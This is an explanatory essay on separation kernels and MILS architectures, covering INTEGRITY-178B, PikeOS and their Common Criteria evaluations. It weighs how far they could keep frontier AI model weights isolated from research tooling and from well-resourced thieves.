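# Separation kernels and MILS architectures as a precedent for computers that hold AI model weights

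## What is a separation kernel, and why consider one for computers that hold model weights?

A separation kernel is a small operating system layer that divides one computer into isolated compartments and lets data pass between them only along routes its designers fixed in advance. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) introduced the separation kernel, and a British military research establishment sponsored the work. Makers of military and aircraft electronics later adopted the idea so that software of differing sensitivity could share one processor, and a broader method of building secure systems, called MILS, developed around it. Both are relevant to AI laboratories, which have a problem the military has had for decades: having to use a valuable secret on a computer that also runs a lot of ordinary software.

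### Plaintext weights on an ordinary server

The secret to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model cheaply and without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the cost of running such a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Weights are also easier to isolate than most of a laboratory's knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is in source code, documents and people's heads, and which someone can give away in a brief conversation.

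Encryption protects weights on disk and on the network, but a server normally has to decrypt them to compute with them, which leaves plaintext weights in its memory. On an ordinary server, one large program, the operating system's kernel, controls all of that memory. Device drivers, the programs that operate the GPU, the disks and the network card, mostly run with the kernel's powers. If a flaw in a network driver gives a thief control of the kernel, the thief can read every other program's memory, even if the program that serves the model has no flaws. On a virtual machine, a thief could also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the layer that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Serious flaws turn up regularly even in software that many people inspect. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading library for encrypting internet traffic.

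A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break its security policy. "Trusted" means only that the policy depends on it. On a GPU server, this base is large. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a monitor for keeping users' data apart on shared GPUs. Its trusted computing base includes a Linux kernel that is 1 million lines long even after the designers stripped it down, a 1.4-million-line driver for CUDA (Nvidia's GPU programming platform), and the CUDA runtime, whose length the designers give as unknown. The monitor itself adds about 5,600 lines.

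That design already uses a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected region of a processor or GPU that the host's software is meant to be unable to read. In the Intel and Nvidia versions that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers, the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory under keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold, so a designer does not have to trust the host. *C8s* (2026), a scheme for running such protected machines under the cluster manager Kubernetes, includes model weights among its assets and treats the hypervisor, host operating system, firmware, drivers and the workload owner's own administrators as untrusted. But the protected region still contains a general-purpose kernel and a huge driver in the same memory as the weights, and a serious bug in either could expose them. A separation kernel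 would divide up the software inside the region, so that a fault in most of it would not expose anything valuable.

### The kernels of the 1970s

*The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea of a small trusted core to the Anderson Panel. In 1972 the panel called for a tamper-proof mechanism that would check every access a program makes to shared data and be small enough to analyze and test completely. It proposed building this mechanism as a security kernel, a single part of the operating system that would hold all the security functions.

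Designers of military systems then put the whole security policy into that kernel. The most influential policy, by Bell and La Padula, barred a program from reading data above its clearance or writing data below it. The second rule stops a program with secret clearance from copying what it has read into an unclassified file.

Rushby showed that ordinary programs easily conflict with these rules. One of his examples is a print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printer. It runs at the highest level because it has to read documents of every classification. After printing an unclassified document, it should delete the file, but deleting counts as writing, and the kernel forbids writing to a lower level. Designers got around this by exempting the spooler from the rules. In KSOS, a security kernel of the period, they also exempted backup programs and parts of the network software.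 Every exempted program then belonged to the trusted computing base, and there was no theory of what anyone had to prove about it.

The approach worked less well for guards, which are trusted components that inspect data passing from a more sensitive part of a system to a less sensitive one. The ACCAT Guard linked a highly classified system to a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a human officer reviewed each message going down. The guard's builders based it on KSOS, whose kernel forbade all downward flow, so sending approved messages down required exceptions to the kernel's rule. Verifying those exceptions took far more effort than planned. Rushby attributed the problem to the expectation that one system-wide policy could describe parts that do quite different jobs, and he didn't blame the builders.

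### Separate machines, simulated

His alternative was to start from physically separate machines, with a private computer for each user and one wire from each computer to a shared file server. Users with different clearances cannot leak data to each other directly, however bad the software on their machines, because no wire connects those machines to each other. Only the file server has to be trusted, and it runs a single program with a single job. A designer can add a print server the same way, with security rules that suit printing.

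A separate computer for every function is often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a kernel whose only task is to make one processor behave like a set of separate computers connected by wires, closely enough that the software on each cannot detect the difference. Each computer becomes a partition, a container with its own memory, processor time and devices, in which software runs as if on its own machine. The wires become a flow policy, which lists which partitions may send data to which others, and through which channels. The kernel enforces only that list. A guard or file server, running in its own partition without special privileges from the kernel, decides whether a particular message is fit to send.

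The file server, the print server and the log-in service still depend on one another, so this separation may only move the difficulty. Rushby granted this, but answered that the same dependencies exist in a conventional system, where they are harder to see. He also argued that engineers can state exactly what a print server needs from a file server, but can't be as exact about a blanket exemption. That seems right, but simulating separate boxes won't help much if a system's trusted parts can't be made small.

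His working example, the Secure User Environment, was a kernel for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer that took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. The designers kept it small by giving each partition a fixed block of memory and letting it run until it yielded the processor. They also banned direct memory access, by which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, because it bypassed the hardware that kept partitions apart. Operators of a GPU server can't do the same, since GPUs normally load their data by direct memory access.

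### MILS

By the 2000s, processors could switch between partitions tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second, and a group of US military agencies and contractors turned the separation kernel idea into a design method. They called it MILS, for "multiple independent levels of security", because it was first used to process several classification levels on one machine with little interaction between them. Rushby's *Separation and Integration in MILS* (2008) recommends treating MILS as just a name rather than an acronym. *High-Assurance, Real-Time MILS Architecture* (2004), by Vanfleet, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, and Beckwith, describes the aim as having far less security-critical code and scrutinising it far more. According to Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006), the F-22 and F-35 fighter programmes already required the approach.

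A MILS design begins with a drawing of the system as boxes joined by arrows. The designer marks the boxes that must be trusted and keeps splitting until each trusted box does something simple. Adding boxes and arrows takes no resources at this stage, so the designer has no reason to limit their number. Data can flow only where there is an arrow, a rule that DeLong and Rudina call default-deny in *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions*.

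A platform then has to enforce the drawing, and a separation kernel is only one way to build it. Rushby also lists separate computers, a single computer that runs one job at a time and is thoroughly wiped in between, and encryption for data that only needs to be stored or moved. A separation kernel makes sense when untrusted software has to share a processor with important software. Rushby estimated its size at a few thousand lines of code, compared with ten thousand or more for the partitioning kernels used in aircraft.

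*Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005) uses the acronym NEAT for the four properties that MILS designers want from the enforcement mechanism. It must be non-bypassable, so that no component can reach another without being checked. It must be evaluable, meaning simple and well specified enough for examiners to reach the level of assurance its job requires. It must be always invoked, so that it checks every message and not just the first. And it must be tamper-proof, so that the software it controls cannot alter its code, settings or data. Most of these requirements were on the Anderson Panel's 1972 list, but MILS differs in how much code has to meet them.

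A product's MILS label is much weaker evidence than those properties. Vendors have claimed MILS compliance since the mid-2000s, but *MILS Architecture*, from the EURO-MILS research project, notes that no standard defined what a MILS kernel must contain.

### A radio that encrypts

According to Kleidermacher (2010), of the kernel vendor Green Hills Software, designers of military radios, for example, conventionally split them into a "red" side, which handles secrets, and a "black" side, which runs the public-facing communications. Rushby worked through the same split for a device that encrypts network traffic, and his reasoning applies to radios too.

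Each packet has a header with its destination and a body with the message. The body must be encrypted before it leaves, but the header must stay readable so that outside equipment can route the packet. In a conventional device, the red software, the black software, the encryptor and the operating system share one machine with no reliable separation between them. Any of them could pass the unencrypted message to the transmitter, so all of them belong to the trusted computing base.

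The MILS drawing has four boxes. Red sends message bodies to the encryptor and headers to a small component called the bypass. Both send their output to black, and there is no arrow from red to black. Only the encryptor and the bypass need to be trusted. The encryptor must encrypt everything it passes on, and the bypass must let through only what looks like a valid header, at a low rate. Red and black can run any software, including malware, without sending out a whole message unencrypted. Boettcher and colleagues point out that the older multilevel policies could not express this arrangement. Under those policies, if red may send to the encryptor and the encryptor may send to black, then red may also send directly to black.

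Rushby implements this design by making the encryptor a separate hardware device and putting red, black, the bypass and the encryptor's driver in four partitions on one processor. The driver is also trusted, so the implementation has a slightly longer list of trusted components than the design.

The bypass is the weak point because malicious red software can encode secrets in its choice of headers. The check in the bypass reduces the rate of this leak to what Rushby called an acceptable level, but not to zero. A slow leak is far less useful for stealing frontier weights, which run to terabytes, than for stealing a cryptographic key, which is short enough to leak in moments.

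Enforcing a one-way arrow also takes more work than the diagram suggests. Suppose an unclassified partition sends data to a secret one faster than the secret one can process it. The secret partition has to signal "wait", and that signal is a second arrow, pointing from secret to unclassified. Untrusted software in the secret partition could leak secrets by varying the timing of these signals, so Rushby puts a trusted filter on the return path. A partition that held weights and took jobs from less trusted software would have the same problem with every acknowledgement it sent.

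### The attacker

How strong the enforcement must be depends on the attacker. RAND defines five security levels for model weights. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly thwart most of the few operations to which the world's most capable cyber institutions give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit cross-industry effort, has since begun to draft a standard for it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

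RAND's benchmarks give reasons both for and against relying on a separation kernel. From SL3 upwards, any code that touches the weights should be minimal, which is what MILS is for. From SL4, RAND wants hardware rather than software assurances to provide the protection at critical points, and a separation kernel is software, even though it relies on the processor's memory protection. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, so a kernel might count as one layer without having to stop an SL5 attacker alone. A kernel would not help against several of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list, such as bribery and armed break-in. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5-class operation.

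Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs and similar chips to protect weights even when an attacker has compromised the host computer. They would also confine machines with direct access to the weights to isolated subnetworks, which they call Weight Enclaves. On these machines, some code must handle plaintext weights, but much of the code does not. Research tooling, the frequently changed software that AI researchers use to run, inspect and modify models, is the hardest of this other code to verify. The question is whether an AI laboratory could use a separation kernel and the MILS method to keep the weight-handling code small and separate from research tooling. The separation would have to withstand an attacker this capable, on GPU machines that the kernel's designers did not have in mind.

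## How do INTEGRITY-178 and PikeOS keep partitions apart?

INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, and PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, are commercial separation kernels that were evaluated under the Common Criteria, the international standard for assessing the security of IT products. The vendor supplies its own description of what the product protects, how it does so and what it assumes, called a security target, and an outside laboratory checks the product against it. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target Version 4.2* (2010) and SYSGO's *Security Target PikeOS Separation Kernel v5.1.3* (2022) describe mostly the same mechanisms.

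### A configuration written before boot

On INTEGRITY-178B, an engineer writes a text file that lists each partition's memory, processor time, devices and the routes it may use to exchange data with other partitions. A Green Hills tool converts this file into tables that the kernel can read, and a loader combines them with the kernel and the applications into a single image. The engineer writes this image to permanent memory on the computer board. At boot, the kernel checks the tables and builds the partitions from them before any application runs. If the kernel encounters an error, it halts.

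The kernel denies any flow that the configuration file does not list. It also has no function for changing the configuration, so a thief who takes over one partition cannot add a route to another. To change it, the operator has to halt the machine and load a new image. The whole flow policy is in one file, which makes it easier to review. Green Hills supplies a utility that turns the generated tables back into readable text, so a reviewer can check them as well as the file the engineer wrote.

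This separation depends on who controls the image, because someone who could replace the image could replace the whole policy. Green Hills Software assumes that physical security protects the loading interface and that the person who writes the configuration is trustworthy.

Green Hills relaxed the static rule slightly between versions. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target Version 1.0* (2008) required the configuration to define every task (thread of execution) in advance. The 2010 version lets a partition create tasks at run time, to support languages such as full Ada and C++. A partition cannot share anything it creates this way with another partition, so the change does not seem to open a new route between partitions.

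PikeOS works similarly. Its configuration is mainly an XML file, and by default no partition can communicate with any other. But PikeOS also has "system partitions", which may call privileged functions, and SYSGO lets these write security settings that the configuration file specifies. Software in a system partition can therefore change the policy. To keep the policy fixed, an engineer would have to leave out system partitions or examine their code as carefully as the kernel's.

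### Memory

Both kernels rely mainly on the processor's memory management unit (MMU) to keep partitions out of each other's memory. Programs use virtual addresses, and the MMU translates each one into a physical location using a page table that the kernel sets up for each partition. Suppose partition B holds a model's weights and code in partition A tries to read them. A's page table has no entry that leads to B's memory, so no address A can use refers to the weights. If A's code tries an address without an entry, the MMU blocks the access and hands control to the kernel. On INTEGRITY-178B, the kernel then halts the offending task.

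A's code cannot edit its own page table either. Processors have at least two modes. Supervisor mode allows every instruction, and user mode allows only some. Ordinary partition code runs in user mode, and only supervisor code can reconfigure the MMU. The page table also records what a partition may do with each piece of memory, so one partition can have permission to read a shared region while another has permission to write to it.

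Partitions can also leave data behind in hardware they take turns using. BSI (2022), the German federal information security office that certified PikeOS 5.1.3, requires a processor that lets the kernel switch partitions without leaving data in the registers, the processor's small internal stores. Green Hills's INTEGRITY-178 clears any resource before reusing it. Caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, are harder to deal with. SYSGO leaves it to the integrator, the engineer who assembles the final system, to decide what happens to caches at a switch, and the options depend on the hardware.

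### Time

A processor core runs one partition at a time. On an ordinary operating system, a program's wait for its turn depends on how busy the other programs are, so it can learn something about them by timing its waits. INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS can instead run partitions on a timetable that repeats after a fixed period, called the major frame. Each partition has a window in the timetable with a set start and length.

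Suppose partitions A, B and C have 40 ms, 30 ms and 20 ms of a 100 ms frame, the last 10 ms are idle, and the flow policy does not allow B to send anything to A. Counting frames from zero, A starts at $100n$ ms in frame $n$. Software in A that reads the clock therefore finds the same start time, and gets the same 40 ms, whether B computes for its full 30 ms or stops after 1 ms.

The drawback is waste. If B finishes after 10 ms, the processor does nothing for the other 20 ms of B's window. Giving that time to A would be more efficient:

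| Time in the frame | Strict timetable | A receives B's unused time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | A | A |
| 40–50 ms | B | B |
| 50–70 ms | nothing | A |
| 70–90 ms | C | C |
| 90–100 ms | nothing | nothing |

Now A's extra time starts at $40 + b$ ms, where $b$ is the number of milliseconds that B worked. Software in A can read the clock and subtract 40 to get $b$. Malicious code in B can choose $b$ to send a message. If it stops at once to signal a 1 and runs to the end of its window to signal a 0, it sends one bit per frame, or ten bits a second. If software in A can measure $b$ to the millisecond, $b$ has 31 possible values, from 0 to 30, so each frame carries almost five bits. At about 50 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over five seconds. These figures assume no noise, so a real channel would be slower. An honest program in B can also leak information if it takes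 longer on some secret inputs than on others, because software in A can observe the difference.

The leak arises because the processor time A gets depends on what B does. The engineer could give A the 10 idle milliseconds at the end of every frame without opening this channel, because A would get them whatever B did.

Both vendors nevertheless let an engineer share time between partitions. Green Hills allows partitions to pool blocks of time. SYSGO allows several partitions to share a window and uses priorities to decide which one runs, but it then no longer guarantees each one a minimum amount of time. If B had the higher priority in a window shared with A, A would run in whatever time B left over, as in the right-hand column. An evaluated kernel can therefore still leak this way if the engineer chose the more efficient option of sharing time.

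A partition can start slightly late even under a strict timetable. If code in B calls a kernel function just before B's window ends, the kernel may still be working on that call when C should start. Green Hills calls this delay "jitter", and its length depends on the function and on how late the call came. In the timetable above, software in C could notice B's late call, but A is less exposed because it starts after 10 idle milliseconds, which would absorb a short delay. B may also slow A by displacing A's data from a cache, and software in A can measure how fast it runs.

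Green Hills Software claims only to limit the capacity of timing channels, and the limit depends on how the engineer sets up scheduling and caching. It also assumes that the software in each partition is trustworthy enough, given the data it can reach, not to exploit such channels. That may be reasonable for a radio whose manufacturer has vetted all the code, but it is a poor assumption for research tooling, which changes constantly and which a thief might control.

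### Kernel memory

The kernel needs memory for its own records, such as which tasks exist and what each is waiting for. If all partitions shared one pool of this memory, code in partition A could create tasks until the pool ran out, and partition B's requests to the kernel would start to fail. A could also send B messages this way, using up the pool to signal a 1 and freeing the memory to signal a 0. B could read the signal by checking whether its own requests succeeded.

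Fixed quotas prevent both problems. On INTEGRITY-178B, everything that a partition creates at run time uses that partition's own memory. Its minimum and maximum allocations are equal, so it can't get more memory from the kernel and doesn't give any back. PikeOS similarly gives each partition a budget of kernel memory, which the integrator sets in the configuration file. Code in A can still exhaust A's quota, but then only A's requests fail.

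Green Hills claims that its INTEGRITY-178 kernel has no covert storage channels, meaning no stored state that one partition can alter and another can inspect without permission. It argues that partitions can share only objects that exist from boot, and that the configuration must authorise each case of sharing. The argument is convincing if the kernel's code matches this description.

### Ports, channels and ARINC 653

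The configuration also defines the routes allowed between partitions. INTEGRITY-178B has Connections, which carry messages, and memory regions that two partitions can share. It also has Links, which give one partition access to an object that belongs to another. Each partition has its own table of objects. To send a message, an application passes the kernel a reference to an object in that table, and the kernel carries out the operation only if the configuration allows it.

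On PikeOS, the integrator can create a one-way channel by connecting a source port in one partition to a destination port in another. A queuing port stores messages until the receiver reads them, up to a configured limit. A sampling port holds only the latest message. PikeOS also supports shared memory, files, direct messages and event signals, all subject to the same configuration.

The type of port affects security. When a queue is full, the sender normally has to wait or gets an error, which creates a return path from receiver to sender, where Rushby wanted a trusted filter. A sampling port avoids this because a new message always replaces the old one. However, it would be a bad way to send prompts to a model, since a second prompt would erase the first if both arrived before the receiver's next window.

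The two port types come from ARINC 653, the avionics industry's standard for partitioned computers. Aircraft makers used to give each function a separate box, with its own weight, power supply and wiring, and they wanted to run several functions on one computer without letting a fault in one disturb the others. ARINC 653 defines partitions with fixed time windows in a repeating major frame, processes inside each partition, ports and channels between partitions, and error handling. It also defines a programming interface, called APEX, so that suppliers can write an application once and move it between vendors' kernels.

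ARINC 653 is mainly meant to contain faults, so that, for example, a crashed display program cannot take processor time from a flight control program. Many of the same mechanisms also stop spying, but conformance to the standard is not evidence that a kernel prevents deliberate leaks.

SYSGO implements the ARINC 653 interface as a library that runs inside a partition without privileges, so a bug in the library should affect only the partition that uses it. INTEGRITY-178B's schedule also gives each partition an offset and a running time within a major frame.

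### Devices

The kernel gives a partition a device by mapping the device's control registers into that partition's memory. The driver can then run inside the partition as ordinary user-mode code, and other partitions have no address for the device. If several partitions need the same network card, one partition can own the card and serve the others through ports.

The MMU checks only the processor's own memory accesses, so it doesn't stop a device that uses direct memory access to read or write memory itself. If partition A controls a network card with direct memory access, code in A can instruct the card to copy partition B's memory to the network or to overwrite the kernel.

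An IOMMU, which is hardware between devices and memory, closes this gap by applying page tables to the devices' accesses, so the kernel can restrict A's card to A's memory. For devices that untrusted partitions can use, BSI requires the integrator either to turn off direct memory access or to control it with an IOMMU, whose driver PikeOS must protect. Without an IOMMU, SYSGO classes the code that controls such a device as "critical" even if it runs in an ordinary partition, and the integrator has to verify it as trusted code.

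An IOMMU does not solve every problem with devices. SYSGO also treats code as critical if it can tamper with a device's BIOS or permanent memory. A thief could use this access to leave something on the device that survives a reboot.

The INTEGRITY-178B evaluation did not cover most of these questions. The evaluated software contained no device drivers, and the computer board relied on its expansion bus only for electrical power. Green Hills describes how customers can add devices and drivers, but customers must then argue that these are safe. A GPU server depends heavily on a device that uses direct memory access, so the evaluated INTEGRITY configuration is very different from what an AI laboratory would run.

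### How the two products differ

| | INTEGRITY-178B (2010) | PikeOS 5.1.3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One kernel, with support code for the processor and the board | A microkernel, plus "system software" that runs in user mode |
| Code in supervisor mode | The kernel and its support code, plus any tasks that the engineer places in kernel space | The microkernel, plus hardware support code and kernel drivers that the integrator adds |
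| Software in partitions | Applications, with support for C++, Ada and POSIX | Anything from a small program to a whole operating system such as Linux |
| Processors | PowerPC 750CXe | 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC |
| Hardware in the evaluation | Included | Excluded |

PikeOS runs less of its code in supervisor mode than INTEGRITY-178B does, but this has limited benefit because its system software is also highly privileged. That software sets up partitions and handles communication between them, and BSI compares it to a partition with every privilege, so a serious flaw there would probably be about as bad as one in the microkernel. In INTEGRITY-178B, all the kernel code runs in the same mode because the PowerPC chip has only two. Green Hills separates the policy-enforcing part from the rest through the structure of the software, which makes the code easier to review but does not confine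 an attacker who is already inside the kernel.

The integrator's additions are a bigger concern on PikeOS. Every PikeOS system needs a platform support package, which starts the hardware and manages its interrupts and timers. The integrator supplies and approves this package. The evaluation did not cover it or any kernel drivers. A working PikeOS machine therefore always has a larger trusted computing base than the part BSI certified, and on a GPU server the additions could be large.

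BSI describes the PikeOS kernel as having limited complexity, which is a judgement rather than a line count. A buyer could usefully compare PikeOS with Rushby's estimate of a few thousand lines for a separation kernel, but a fair count would have to include the system software, the platform package and any kernel drivers as well as the microkernel.

PikeOS is the more flexible host. Its partitions can run Linux or the real-time systems RTEMS and OSEK as ordinary untrusted software. In its marketing, SYSGO calls PikeOS a hypervisor and promises that a failure in a Linux-based display "can never compromise" a car's braking system. That promise is about the spread of faults. On leaks, BSI warns that PikeOS cannot guarantee that there are no side channels or covert channels, because the underlying hardware is imperfect, and that the integrator has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

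A laboratory's GPU servers generally use x86 or ARM chips, and PikeOS runs on both. On ARM, the 2022 certificate covers four core designs, the Cortex-A35, A53, A57 and A72, which are modest by data-centre standards. SYSGO expects customers to use hardware suited to embedded systems. BSI (2023) issued a further certificate for the same PikeOS version on two NXP processors, the LS1023A and LS1043A.

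### Aircraft and other systems

Green Hills has named the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the Airbus A380 airliner among the aircraft that use INTEGRITY-178B. SYSGO has named the Airbus A400M military transport and the A350 airliner for PikeOS. In a SYSGO presentation, *Common Criteria Certification for Real-Time Applications with IoT-Gateways*, Gueguen and Maudire (2023) claim that PikeOS is widely used in defence and aerospace. SYSGO also markets it for cars, railways, medical devices and factories.

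These are vendors' claims, and a list of aircraft gives little information about security. An aircraft maker may use a partitioning kernel on a machine that holds no secret data, only to keep a crash in one program from affecting another. Even when the machine does hold secrets, the customer's configuration, drivers and timetable determine how much of the separation takes effect.

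## What did Common Criteria evaluation establish, and why did the NSA withdraw its separation kernel profile?

Few customers can examine a separation kernel's source code, so most rely on an outside laboratory. Common Criteria evaluators examined INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS far more closely than anyone examines most commercial software, and the resulting certificates are good evidence about the kernels. But each certificate applies to one version of the software on specified hardware. On a GPU server, much of the trusted computing base would be code and chips that no evaluator had examined.

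### How an evaluation works

A vendor first defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact version of the product and the parts of it that the laboratory will examine. The vendor also writes the security target, which lists the security claims to be evaluated, so the claims can be very different for two products with the same rating. Governments and other large buyers address this with protection profiles, each a standard set of requirements for one type of product. A vendor can ask a laboratory to evaluate a product against a profile.

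The laboratory checks the vendor's evidence and tests the product. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The authority is BSI in Germany and, in the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a programme that the NSA manages.

The EAL records how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how much the product protects. In version 3.1 of the standard, which BSI used for PikeOS, the three levels that matter here differ as follows:

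| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL3 | A description of the interfaces and main subsystems, without source code | The developer tests the interfaces and subsystems, and the evaluators repeat a sample and add tests of their own | Basic |
| EAL5 | A semiformal design down to individual modules, and the source code, with a sample of it mapped to the design | The developer's tests also reach individual modules | Moderate |
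| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy, and a map from the design to all the source code | The developer's tests cover every interface completely | High |

A semiformal description uses a notation with fixed rules and defined meanings, and a formal one also has a mathematical basis.

A plus sign after the level means the vendor met extra requirements, often from a higher level. PikeOS 5.1.3 has EAL5+ partly because SYSGO mapped all of its source code to the design and the kernel passed AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding vulnerability analysis in the standard. EAL6 normally requires both, but it also requires a formal policy model, which the PikeOS evaluation did not include.

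In the last column, "high" refers to a score that evaluators give each possible attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack that takes more than six months scores 19 points for time, and one that needs experts in several fields scores 8 for expertise. An attack with both features scores at least 27, and under the evaluators' rules anything from 25 upwards is "beyond high". A product can be open to such an attack and still pass AVA_VAN.5. The SL5 Task Force assumes an attacker with 1,000 experts working for years, so the toughest Common Criteria test does not cover the attacker that a frontier laboratory would have to plan for.

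### What the SKPP required

The SKPP is the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), from the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm. "High robustness" was the US government's term for products meant to protect very valuable data against very capable attackers. A team from the Naval Postgraduate School and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government, spent four years writing the profile. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues later explained the team's choices in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*.

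The main requirement was a flow policy with two layers. One layer, which I'll write as $P$, lists the permitted flows between whole partitions. The other, $S$, lists which program may read or write which resource, such as a region of memory. In the original draft, a program $s$ could access a resource $r$ in mode $m$ (read or write) only if both layers permitted it:

$$\text{allowed}(s,r,m) \iff (s,r,m)\in S \;\wedge\; (p(s),p(r),m)\in P$$

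Here $p(s)$ and $p(r)$ are the partitions that contain the program and the resource.

Suppose one partition holds research tooling and another holds a model's weights and a buffer for its outputs. Researchers need the outputs, so $P$ has to let the tooling partition read from the weight partition. With $P$ alone, any program in the tooling partition could read the weights too. $S$ can restrict this access to one program reading only the output buffer. Giving each program only the access it needs is called least privilege.

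Levin and colleagues argued for keeping both layers, although $S$ alone could describe the permitted flows. $S$ can have too many entries for a security officer to check easily. If both layers apply, the officer can read the much shorter $P$ and know that no mistake in $S$ will open a route between partitions that $P$ forbids.

The published SKPP was looser. It let vendors enforce only one layer, as some had wanted, and leave entries in $S$ blank, in which case the kernel used $P$. If a vendor enforced only $S$, an "allow" entry there would permit a flow between partitions even if $P$ did not. Levin and colleagues suggested that vendors use the stricter original rule by default, since the final rule also permits everything the original does. An AI laboratory that wrote its own requirements should probably also default to the stricter rule.

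The SKPP also gave customers a way to identify which programs they had to trust. An engineer picks a set of flows between partitions that contains no loops, and any program that causes a flow outside the set must be trusted. In the example above, prompts go from the tooling to the weights and outputs come back, which makes a loop. If the engineer's set includes only the flow of prompts, the program that returns outputs, a guard, has to be trusted. The SKPP left the customer to make sure the guard was good enough.

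To get a certificate under the SKPP, a vendor also had to:

- give the evaluators a formal model of the security policy (Levin and colleagues thought the rule above, or its final version, could serve as the core of one);
- analyse covert channels, using $P$ to decide which flows between partitions counted as illicit;
- submit the hardware to specification checks, security testing and a vulnerability assessment, which was a new kind of requirement;
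- plan how to keep the rating valid as the product changed.

According to Aviation Today, the NSA takes part in US evaluations at EAL5 or above. For the SKPP, its staff also did their own penetration testing. This is a much stronger process than letting a vendor choose its own claims. A kernel relies on its processor to keep partitions apart, so the SKPP treated the two as one product, which is why the INTEGRITY certificates name a particular circuit board.

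### The certificates

| Product | Level | Issued | Hardware | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B | EAL6+ | 1 September 2008 | Compact PCI card with a PowerPC 750CXe; a second board from July 2009 | Archived, ended 20 July 2012 |
| INTEGRITY-178B, version 4.2 | EAL6+ | 31 January 2011 | The same Compact PCI card | More than 15 years old; no maintenance by 2020, according to SYSGO |
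| PikeOS 4.2.4 | EAL3+ | 7 March 2022 | 64-bit x86, ARMv7 and ARMv8 processors | Valid until 6 March 2027 |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 | EAL5+ | 20 September 2022 | 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC processors | Valid until 19 September 2027 |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 for NXP | EAL5+ | 18 September 2023 | NXP LS1023A and LS1043A | Valid until 17 September 2028 |

INTEGRITY's 2008 certificate initially covered one board, but NIAP accepted a maintenance update that added a processor board for the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35. NIAP could therefore extend a certificate to new hardware, though both boards had PowerPC chips. The 2011 evaluation covered only one version of the software on the original board. These records come from sec-certs, a database of security certificates, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011).

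The assurance behind a PikeOS certificate depends on the version. BSI (2022) certified version 4.2.4 at EAL3, plus a requirement for handling flaws reported after release. At that level, evaluators had to consider only basic attackers. Six months later, BSI certified version 5.1.3 at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, which required evaluators to consider highly capable attackers. SYSGO's *Security Certification* page still lists 5.1.3 as the certified kernel.

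A BSI certificate now lasts at most five years, because attack methods improve. BSI recommends reassessing products more often, for example every year. Other governments recognise the PikeOS 5.1.3 certificates only up to EAL4 under the main European agreement, and only up to EAL2 plus flaw handling under the worldwide one, which includes the United States. An American laboratory could still read the evidence and draw its own conclusions, but it could not expect a US agency to accept the certificates as EAL5.

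### What the PikeOS evaluators tested

SYSGO had already tested PikeOS 5.1.3 with its own test suites, which exercised nearly 100% of the code. Up to 2.2% of those tests failed, depending on the platform and the suite. The evaluators, from the company atsec, concluded that none of the failures affected the functions under evaluation. They also reran SYSGO's tests and wrote others that gave the kernel malformed configuration data.

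The penetration testers bypassed SYSGO's libraries by sending handcrafted messages to the PikeOS system software and calling the kernel directly with unexpected system call numbers. No attack within the "high" range succeeded, provided the customer took all the measures SYSGO asked for.

The evaluators looked for attacks on PikeOS at the "high" level and found none that worked, which is good evidence but not proof that none exist. SYSGO's *Common Criteria* page overstates this result by describing it as proof that only attackers beyond "high" could breach PikeOS in practice. The evaluators' detailed technical report is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how hard they looked.

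The evaluators ran their penetration tests only on a PowerPC board. SYSGO ran the same tests on ARM machines and on an x86 PC with an Intel i7 processor, and the evaluators inspected the logs. This is probably a reasonable way to find bugs in the kernel's own code, because BSI considers all but one of the tests independent of the platform. However, the tests give little information about how the kernel would behave on a large server processor with many cores.

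### What lay outside the boundary

The 2011 evaluation of INTEGRITY covered more of the machine than the 2022 evaluation of PikeOS, because the SKPP included the hardware. Green Hills Software (2010) also put its board support package, the code that adapts the kernel to a particular board, inside the evaluated configuration. But the board was very simple, and the evaluated software had no device drivers.

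BSI's general certificate for PikeOS excludes SYSGO's platform package and all kernel drivers. The 2023 certificate for two NXP chips was an attempt to fill that gap. It adds the platform package for those chips, a driver for hardware virtualisation and a clock manager, all of which run with the same privileges as the kernel. It also covers a network driver, which runs in an ordinary partition and so is not part of the code that enforces separation.

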